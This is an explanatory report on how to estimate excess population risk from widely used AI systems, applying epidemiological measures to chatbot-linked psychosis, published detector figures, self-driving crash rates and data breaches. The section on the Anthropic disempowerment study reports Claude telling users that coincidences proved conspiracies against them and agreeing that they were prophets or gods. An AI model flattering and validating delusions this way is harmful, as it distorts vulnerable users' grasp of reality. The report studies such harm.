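# Estimating excess population risk from widely used AI systems

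## What excess risk means and why near-universal use hides it

Excess risk is how much more often a harm occurs in a population than it would have without a given exposure. Epidemiologists developed the idea for tobacco, diet and medicines. It also applies to AI systems once enough people use them. The harms that have drawn most attention so far are suicide and psychosis among users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, through delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is an informal label for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use, not a diagnosis.

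OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. One pooled estimate from international studies is that about 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's users fell ill at exactly that rate, some 240,000 of them would develop one every year, or about 4,600 a week, and many would have used the chatbot in the days before. This would happen even if ChatGPT were harmless, and in slightly smaller numbers if it protected people. So a thousand stories of users who became psychotic do not show whether psychosis has become more common.

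Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS) reached a similar view in August. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a growing body of research that finds a correlation between chatbot use and emotional harm, but little research that would support a causal claim about whole populations.

### The basic quantities

Incidence is the number of new cases of a harm in a population over a stated period, usually per 100,000 person-years. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time or during a given period, whenever it began. A psychotic disorder can last for decades, so its prevalence is far higher than its yearly incidence, and confusing the two can throw an estimate off by a large factor. Whether chatbots make people ill is a question about incidence, because a product released in 2022 cannot have started an illness that began in 2015, though it may have made that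 illness worse. A company that counts the users who show signs of psychosis in a given week is measuring something closer to prevalence.

Person-time is the sum of the time each person was under observation. Someone who opens an account at the start of September adds four months to that year's total. Researchers measure it this way because people drop out. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) gives the example of a thirty-year study of domestic violence. Women who die of something else during the study can no longer become cases, so a denominator that still includes them makes the risk look too low. Chatbot users often cancel or move to a competitor, and some come back after six months.

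The rate ratio is the incidence among exposed people divided by the incidence among comparable unexposed people. A ratio of 1.05 means 5% more cases per person-year among the exposed. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from making the two groups comparable. If lonely people both use chatbots more and fall ill more, the ratio will exceed 1 even if chatbots have no effect on illness, a distortion epidemiologists call confounding.

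Excess risk is actual incidence minus baseline incidence, which is the incidence expected had the AI system or model version not been in use. It can be negative. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the exposure, so every method needs a stand-in for it. The epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld used the same idea to define cause in 1957. His definition, which *Educational note* reproduces, is that a factor causes a disease if less of the factor leads to less of the disease.

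Most diseases need several causes at once. The same note describes a 1976 model in which "component causes" produce a case only in combination, as smoking and oral contraceptives may do in a young woman who has a heart attack. A psychotic episode might likewise need an inherited vulnerability, weeks of bad sleep and a chatbot that agrees with everything. If any one of these were missing, the episode would not occur. Evidence of one cause, such as a family history of psychosis or a chatbot log, therefore doesn't rule out the others.

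### Rose's argument

Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separated two questions that doctors tend to treat as one: why a particular person fell ill, and why a population has so much of the illness. The answers can be completely different, and a study designed to answer the first question may be unable to answer the second.

His illustration was a country in which everybody smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers there compare lung cancer patients with healthy people and find identical smoking in both groups. They find only inherited differences, so they conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. Those differences do explain which smokers get lung cancer, but smoking explains why so many people get it. A real example comes from Scotland, where the water is soft nearly everywhere and the softness of a town's supply had no visible relation to its deaths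 from heart disease. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, places with harder water clearly tended to have fewer of these deaths (r = −0.67).

The cigarette example also applies to chatbots. If every adult uses one, a careful study of psychosis patients will find that they used chatbots about as much as their neighbours did but differed in family history, drug use or isolation. A company could accurately cite the study as evidence that vulnerable people fall ill. The results would be much the same whether chatbots had raised the national rate of psychosis by half or not changed it.

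Rose also pointed out that a large group at small risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 of a birth with Down's syndrome, but they had 78% of all births and so about half of the affected ones. Similarly, if a chatbot slightly raises everyone's risk, safeguards aimed only at visibly fragile users could leave much of the excess in place.

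When nearly everyone in a population uses AI systems, researchers can look for differences in use between populations or changes within one population over time. Studies of individuals worked for smoking because about half the people in the populations studied smoked. About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, so excess risk is probably easier to study now than it will be in the near future.

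### Levin's formula, with a worked example

The population attributable fraction, or PAF, is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* writes it as actual incidence minus counterfactual incidence, divided by actual incidence. Morton Levin had found a short cut in 1953, while working on smoking and lung cancer. It needs only the exposed share of the population, p, and the rate ratio, RR:

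PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

*An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains that the formula comes from splitting cases into expected and excess ones. If the expected cases, those that would occur with nobody exposed, are set at 1, the exposed share p adds p(RR − 1) excess cases. The fraction is the excess divided by the total.

The example below assumes a population of 100 million adults, a baseline of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years, and a rate ratio of 1.05 for chatbot use. The rate ratio illustrates a small effect and does not come from any measurement.

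| Assumed example, one year | 60% exposed | 95% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected with no exposure | 26,600 | 26,600 |
| Excess cases | about 800 | about 1,260 |
| Excess as a share of all cases (PAF) | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Number of non-users | 40 million | 5 million |
| Cases among non-users | 10,640 | 1,330 |
| Chance variation in that last count (95% range) | ±1.9% | ±5.4% |

The added risk is about one extra case per 75,000 users a year, which no psychiatrist would notice in a clinic but which amounts to hundreds of people across the country. As use spreads from 60% to 95%, the number of excess cases grows by more than half, but the evidence gets weaker because chance variation in the non-users' case count becomes larger than the 5% effect researchers are trying to detect. At 100% use there would be 1,330 excess cases, and researchers couldn't calculate a rate ratio because there would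 be no non-users for comparison.

Pooling several years of data would reduce chance variation, but it would not correct for differences between users and the five million remaining non-users. Suppose the non-users' background incidence is 10% higher than the users', for reasons unrelated to AI. Non-users then fall ill at a rate of 29.3 per 100,000 and users at 27.9. The rate ratio is 0.95, so a product that causes 1,260 cases a year appears protective.

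Current non-users already differ from users in ways that matter for mental health. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use one, against 34% of those under 30. Of all non-users, 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% worry about their personal information and 55% don't know how to use a chatbot. Census data from June 2025, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), put household AI use at 40.2% where income was under $25,000 and 76.7% where it was $150,000 or more. The figure was 66.7% among employed people and 44.1% among unemployed people. Poverty and unemployment are associated with higher rates of mental illness. Worry about data privacy is ordinary when 79% of a large group report it, but if only a few per cent of the population still refused the technology, some of their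 suspicion could be an early symptom of mental illness.

*Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that, even with the right rate ratio, Levin's formula gives the true fraction only when there is no confounding. In the paper's invented population, inactive people more often have high blood pressure and also have more disease for other reasons. The true fraction is 20%, but Levin's formula gives 18.4% because it applies the average person's baseline risk to exposed people, whose baseline is higher. The formula would probably give too low a fraction for chatbots too, since psychotic disorders tend to begin in early adulthood and young adults are the heaviest users.

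An alternative formula from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids the problem by multiplying the share of *cases* who had the exposure by (RR − 1)/RR. In the blood-pressure example that is 0.6 × (0.5/1.5), or exactly 20%. The formula holds as long as the rate ratio is the same across the groups that differ in baseline risk. However, it requires knowing how many patients used the product, and a clinic that never asks about chatbots won't have that information. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that the absolute error in Levin's formula shrinks towards zero as exposure approaches 100%, but near-universal use removes the comparison needed to estimate the rate ratio.

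### Compared with what

Whether a model raises the incidence of psychosis depends on the alternative it is compared with. People in this debate use three different alternatives and often switch between them.

Comparing the model with no AI measures the effect of the exposure itself, much as a trial tests a drug against a placebo. This comparison suits someone who wants to know whether chatbots can cause psychosis. Engineers deciding whether to ship a model need to compare it with its predecessor. But a company that replaces a flattering model with a more careful one can truthfully report that harm fell, even if both versions cause more harm than no AI would. The attributable fraction can be calculated against a baseline other than zero exposure. Ferguson and colleagues note that researchers do this for exposures such as blood pressure, which nobody can reduce to zero.

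Another comparison is with whatever people would otherwise turn to, such as a search engine, a forum or nobody. A regulator needs this comparison before withdrawing a product, and it resembles a trial of a new drug against the usual treatment. For many people, having nobody to turn to is a realistic alternative. In 2023, 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode, and 40% of them received no treatment, according to government figures cited by Mills Rodrigo. Search engines now include AI too. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

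There can be three different estimates of excess risk for a single model. The incidences in this table are again assumed, including the rate for the current model, which has 60 million users, of whom 27.9 per 100,000 fall ill each year.

| Assumed alternative | Assumed incidence under it | Excess cases from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and nothing in its place | 26.6 | about 800 more |
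| The predecessor model | 29.3 | about 800 fewer |
| Search, forums or nobody | 27.1 | about 480 more |

Health records from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 do not match any row exactly. People then had search engines and forums but no chatbot of this kind, and much besides AI has changed since.

### Gross and net harm

Excess risk measures only net harm, which is the number of cases a system causes (gross harm) minus the number it prevents. An excess of 800 cases could mean that the system caused 800 and prevented none, or that it caused 5,000 and prevented 4,200. National incidence would be the same in both cases.

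In a 2025 test by the Stanford computer scientist Jared Moore and others, which Mills Rodrigo describes, commercial chatbots responded appropriately to simulated users with suicidal thoughts 80% of the time. An appropriate response does not necessarily prevent a suicide, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Still, a system that usually responds well but sometimes badly could help some people and harm others over hundreds of millions of conversations.

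If a product prevented as many cases of harm as it caused, its net harm of zero would be a strong argument against withdrawing it. That would not be a defence against the family of someone the product had harmed. Engineers would also still have reason to work on it, because they might be able to eliminate the cases it causes while still preventing the others.

Because of this distinction, the share of cases that are excess can't be read as the probability that the chatbot caused a given patient's case. With a rate ratio of 1.05, about 4.8% of the cases among users are excess cases, but a given patient's probability may be much higher. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes equating the two as a common fallacy. In the version with 5,000 caused cases, the chatbot played a necessary part in about 30% of the roughly 16,800 cases among users, and the rate ratio is still 1.05. Timing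 can widen the gap, because courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have come later. A chatbot that only brings episodes forward by six months is therefore a cause of every one of them, yet it adds almost nothing to the total over a decade.

### How close to universal use is

AI use is heading toward near-universal but has not reached it. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), from a February survey of 5,119 people, found that 51% did not use chatbots at all. Another 25% used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), based on the same survey, shows that use differs greatly by age.

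| US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Use them for emotional support | Read AI search summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 13% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 4% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% | 38% |

Among American teenagers, 64% use chatbots and 28% do so almost daily, according to a 2025 Pew survey that JCOTS cites.

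Who counts as exposed depends on how chatbots might cause harm. If any contact with a chatbot raises the risk of psychosis, about two thirds of young adults are exposed. If only long, emotionally charged conversations raise it, perhaps a fifth or fewer are exposed. That leaves many unexposed people for comparison, though people who seek emotional support from software will differ from those who don't.

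Estimates of how many Americans use AI at all vary widely. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put use at 31.3% of working-age people in the first quarter. A poll by Ipsos (2026) with the research institute Epoch AI, published in April, found that 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reported 65% in May. With the assumed rate ratio of 1.05, the attributable fraction is 1.5% at the lowest of these estimates and 3.1% at the highest.

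Frequent use is even harder to measure. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, but Pew had already found 24% using chatbots daily in February. Question wording probably explains part of the gap. Changes in wording also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that its October questions, including the scale for days of use, differ from those of earlier waves.

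Generative AI use varies more between countries than between American age groups. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used generative AI was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 48.6% in Norway and 47.8% in France. The world figure was 17.8%, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. Microsoft scales these estimates up from activity on its own platforms, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). In the six countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), weekly use rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

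Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 67% told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to try one within twelve months, and only 5% said they were very or extremely likely to. But some non-users still encounter AI through search. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults read AI search summaries and 49% used chatbots, so at least a fifth of the people who never use a chatbot were reading a language model's output.

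## Choosing the denominator

To calculate how often chatbots harm people, researchers can divide the amount of harm by the number of people, accounts, conversations, messages, or hours of use, or by the smaller number of people already at risk. The choice can change the rate several hundredfold, even though the number of people harmed stays the same. The table uses assumed numbers for one week in which a chatbot encouraged delusions in 700 of its one million users.

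| Denominator | Assumed total | Assumed number affected | Rate per 100,000 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 700 | 70 | How likely is a user to be affected this week? |
| Accounts | 1,250,000 | 700 | 56 | How many accounts might need a review? |
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 1,400 | 14 | How often does a conversation go wrong? |
| Messages | 80,000,000 | 5,600 | 7 | How much of the traffic is harmful? |
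| Hours of use | 2,000,000 | 700 | 35 | How much harm comes with each hour spent? |
| Users with a past psychotic episode | 20,000 | 500 | 2,500 | How dangerous is the product for a vulnerable person? |

The harm looks ten times rarer per message than per user, because even affected users send most of their messages about other things. An engineer comparing two models may well want the rate per conversation, which shows how a model behaves each time someone opens a chat, but that rate is a poor guide to public health. If everyone doubled their use of the chatbot by asking for recipes, the rates per conversation and per message would roughly halve, yet the chatbot would still have encouraged delusions in the same 700 people.

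The denominator for excess risk should count people over a period of time. Company logs record accounts, and the number of accounts only approximates the number of people, because one person may have separate work and private accounts and a family may share one.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-known figures on signs of mental illness among chatbot users. The company estimated both the share of users and the share of messages showing possible signs of three problems in a given week.

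| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A newspaper could accurately have reported the first row as 7 in 10,000 users or 1 in 10,000 messages. Gizmodo converted both rates into counts using OpenAI's totals at the time, and got about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. That is about three flagged messages per flagged user, while the average user sent about 22 messages in total. Dividing messages by users doesn't work for the suicide row, because OpenAI included only explicit signs when counting users but also included implicit signs when counting messages. The rows also can't be added together, because some users appear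 in more than one.

The user rate and the message rate can also change differently over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it. If the average user went from 22 messages a week to 44, and the same share of users showed signs of psychosis, the message rate would drop from 0.01% to 0.005%. Someone who saw only that rate would probably conclude that ChatGPT had become safer.

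A weekly rate of 0.07%, or 70 per 100,000 users, is not comparable to the annual incidence of psychotic disorders, which is about 26.6 per 100,000. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT users fall ill at about 2.6 times the normal rate. Multiplying the weekly rate by 52 to get a yearly figure makes the error worse, giving 3,640 per 100,000, or 137 times the normal rate.

OpenAI's figure is closer to a prevalence than to an incidence, and long-standing illness could account for nearly all of it. If 400 in every 100,000 users have a long-standing psychotic disorder, and one in six of them writes something in a given week that OpenAI's system would flag, then the system would flag about 67 in every 100,000 users that week even if there were no new cases.

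The figure is also based on signs of illness, whereas incidence is based on diagnoses. OpenAI's category includes mania, a state of extreme energy and elation typical of bipolar disorder, which mostly falls outside the incidence figure of 26.6. People may also write alarming messages because they have taken a drug, have a fever or are working on a novel. Someone with severe psychosis who only asks ChatGPT about tax returns would not be counted.

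It is also unclear how many different people OpenAI flags over a longer period. With a stable user base, the yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week and about 3.6% if they were different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this fifty-fold range by counting distinct users over a year. To calculate incidence, it would then have to count only the people whose first signs came after a long period of use without any, divide that count by person-time, and check a sample against medical records.

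The suicide figure has the same problem. It counts users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 150 per 100,000 in a week, so it is not comparable to a national suicide rate, which counts deaths in a year. Most people who express suicidal intent do not die by suicide.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which it published in February, gave none. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the old rate of 0.07%, a billion users would mean 700,000 people a week, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that rate still holds. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods developed and that later estimates might not be comparable. A new figure of 0.05% would therefore be weak evidence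 of a decline unless OpenAI also ran the old detector on the new conversations.

### Rare signs and false alarms

Any system that searches hundreds of millions of users for something rare will flag some people who don't have it, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. Similarly, a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

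Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Anyone who knows both can work back from the flagged share to the true one with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flagged people into real cases and false alarms:

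flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI has published neither number for its detector. The error rates in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are for the model's replies to deliberately difficult test cases. It is also unclear whether the 0.07% is a raw share or one OpenAI had already corrected. The next table shows results for several assumed detectors, with the 0.07% treated as raw.

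| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share if 0.07% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.088% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 0.075% |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.025% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 0.040% |
| 80% | 99.93% | about zero |
| 80% | 99.90% | below zero, which is impossible |

With 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, about 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be false alarms. The other 160,000 would be real cases, and the detector would have missed 40,000 more. If specificity were 99.93% instead, false alarms alone could account for all 560,000 flags. Sensitivity matters much less here because it applies only to the few real cases, while specificity applies to everyone else.

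Measuring specificity well enough to settle the matter would take OpenAI's clinicians a lot of work. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, they would have to review about 190,000 randomly chosen users who did not have the condition. Edwards and colleagues show what can happen with far fewer. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered that to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost no HIV. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that had checked the test included only 32 people without the virus.

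The share of ChatGPT conversations that concern mental health also depends on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 conversations from a public dataset. They found that 0.21% involved a real, identifiable person seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way.

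On a sample of 370 conversations that people had also labelled, the classifier's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 95%. With those figures and the 4.90%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true share slightly below zero, because a 5% false-alarm rate would by itself flag more conversations than the classifier did. The sample may have differed from the full dataset, the human labels may not have matched the broad definition, or the specificity estimate may be too low by chance. That estimate comes from roughly 330 conversations, and the actual specificity could easily be 97%, which would make the true share about 2.3%. The interval that McBain and colleagues report, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error, so it greatly overstates how precisely anyone knows the true share.

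False alarms also distort comparisons over time. With the assumed detector, which has 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the flagged share rises only from 0.07% to 0.09% when the true share doubles from 0.025% to 0.05%. A doubling of illness therefore looks like a 29% increase. The flagged share would also reach 0.09% if illness stayed at 0.025% and specificity fell to 99.93%. Specificity could fall simply because a detector that clinicians tested mainly on English is now used on more conversations in other languages.

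### What a rate per conversation leaves out

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts conversations. The team, from Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude), the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

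The classifiers found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, more than any other severe problem. In some, Claude told users that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against them, and in others it agreed that they were prophets or gods.

That 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. It is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's figure is a share of people active in a week. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour by the model. A user with delusions whom the chatbot gently contradicted would count in OpenAI's figure but not in theirs.

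Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not calculate how many users were affected. That number depends heavily on how much severe conversations cluster in the same users, so the same rate per conversation can correspond to very different public health situations. At a rate of 0.076%, if the risk were the same in every conversation, about 18% of users who have five conversations a week (260 a year) would have at least one severe conversation in a year. If each affected user had 20 severe conversations, the share would be about 1%. Clustering seems likely because, in the most common pattern, users sought out and built on the distortions themselves.

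The overall rate also depends on what else people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, compared with around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers doubled their use and everyone else's stayed the same, the overall rate could fall by as much as 29%, even though nothing had changed for people asking about their relationships.

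About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. If all the severe reality distortion occurred in those conversations, which is an extreme assumption, the rate among them would be 23%. Even if the true rate were a tenth of that, it would be far more useful to a doctor advising a vulnerable patient than the overall rate of 0.076%.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, because someone who acts on a false belief may never return to tell Claude. However, their classifiers could have overcounted. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human rating, but a moderate conversation rated severe would still meet that standard. With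 only 76 severe conversations in 100,000, a small number of such mistakes could make up much of the total.

The paper estimates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users, their topics and the model's behaviour resemble Claude's in one week of December.

### Miles as a denominator

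Driving has a much better denominator than conversation does. A car can crash only while it is on the road, an odometer measures how far it went, and human drivers' mileage is available for comparison. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes these rates for city streets:

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
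|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault. They also include people outside the car, such as a cyclist hit by an empty robotaxi. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference.

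Even so, crash risk per mile varies from place to place. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could more than triple its benchmark by moving from Phoenix to San Francisco. Waymo's analysts use local crash records, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing by exposure improves on raw counts but makes a comparison valid only if places and operating conditions match too.

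An estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, while Waymo must report even very minor crashes to the federal government. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for the unreported crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, down from 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety accounted for differences in reporting by removing robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Researchers read reports that several companies filed between 2021 and 2024, covering 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to tell the police. The rest included trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

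On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that the industry has no common standard for safety claims.

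*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crashes rather than miles as its denominator, comparing the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven vehicles. This can show that a smaller share of robotaxi crashes are of a given type, but not whether robotaxis crash less often.

Even a simple comparison of crash rates can mislead if the rates count different things. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so dividing it by the national rate of crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, would make Waymo look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

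Critics also object to the choice of human drivers used for comparison. Gothamist reports on researchers who want to compare Waymo with New York's professional for-hire drivers, whom they describe as 14 times safer than typical drivers. Waymo replied that its record in one place shouldn't be extrapolated to another, and it says on its safety page that no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types. The average driver is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing ordinary car trips would reduce injuries, but if robotaxis mainly replace taxis, they should be compared with professional drivers.

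A rate per mile leaves out how many miles people travel. If robotaxis were so cheap that people took many more trips, total injuries could rise even as each mile became safer. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the human miles they replaced before total injuries rose. Chatbots differ because a small risk per conversation could become a large risk per person if the number of conversations keeps growing.

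### When the victims are not users

A robotaxi can injure pedestrians, so dividing pedestrian injuries by the number of passengers would not measure pedestrians' risk. Similarly, a criminal may use AI to break into a retailer's computers and steal the data of customers who have never used a chatbot. Dividing such thefts by the number of AI users would make the harm look smaller whenever more law-abiding people took up AI.

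Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The total since April was 2,094, already above the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. September's total was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

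One sensible denominator is the number of companies that hold personal data and have to report to the commission, multiplied by time. The number of companies hardly changes over six months, so it cancels out of a comparison, leaving reports per day. Reports arrived at fewer than 7 a day in spring, 10 a day in September and about 52 a day in early October.

For the public, the population of Japan is the better denominator, but then the numerator should count each person once. The figure of 260 million people affected since April is about twice the country's population because it counts many people more than once. It also depends heavily on six breaches that each exposed more than 10 million people, four of which were among the October reports.

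The 830 reports also may not represent 830 separate attacks. When criminals break into a cloud provider, every company that stores data there may have to file a report. If 400 of the reports came from one such break-in, there would be 431 separate attacks. Companies may also have looked harder for intruders once the first large breaches were in the news, which would raise the share of attacks that were detected and reported. The commission's data leave out financial and telecoms firms.

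The size of the increase also depends on the category. Japan received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches of all kinds in the last fiscal year, down from 21,007 the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026). Unauthorised access in early October was up about fifteenfold on last year's average pace. If other kinds of breach continued at their usual rate, total breaches less than doubled.

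It is much harder to say how much of the rise AI caused. At September's pace, there would have been about 162 reports in 16 days, so about 670 of the 830 were above that baseline. At the spring pace, the excess was at least 725. Both numbers include the effect of everything that changed, such as a newly discovered flaw in widely used software or a gang starting to target Japan.

Levin's formula doesn't help, because it requires a rate ratio, and attackers with AI can reach every company on the internet, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Miettinen's alternative starts from the cases, but investigators would need to know how many of the attacks involved AI, and Nippon.com reports only that people think many of them did. Even a complete count would overstate AI's contribution, because some attackers would have succeeded without it. If investigators found AI in 90% of the attacks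 and judged that half of those would have succeeded anyway, AI would account for 45% of the total. They might establish the 90% from evidence on the victims' computers, but they would have to guess how many of those attacks would have succeeded without AI.

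## Counting the cases that people attribute to AI

Doctors, relatives and journalists have blamed chatbots for many individual illnesses and deaths. Adding up these cases does not measure the harm done by AI, because a case is counted only if someone falls ill or dies and someone else learns that the person used AI, suspects a connection and reports it. The count can rise because any of these steps became more common, even if the excess risk has not changed.

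### Two searches of hospital records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the records of a psychiatric service in a Danish region of 1.4 million people. Between September 2022 and June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients and its staff wrote 10.7 million notes about them. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, and found 181 matching notes, about one in 59,000, concerning 126 patients.

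Two of the researchers independently read all of these notes and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

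The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's weekly figure only by coincidence, and the Danish authors warn that their results do not give an incidence rate. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. The number of chatbot users missed could be very large. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. If 5% of the Danish patients had used one for any purpose, there would be about 2,700 users, but the search found only 126.

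The 38 and the 32 also don't show that harm slightly outweighs benefit, because psychiatric staff write notes mainly about problems. A patient who slept better after talking to ChatGPT might never mention it, and someone who stayed well with a chatbot's help might have no notes at all.

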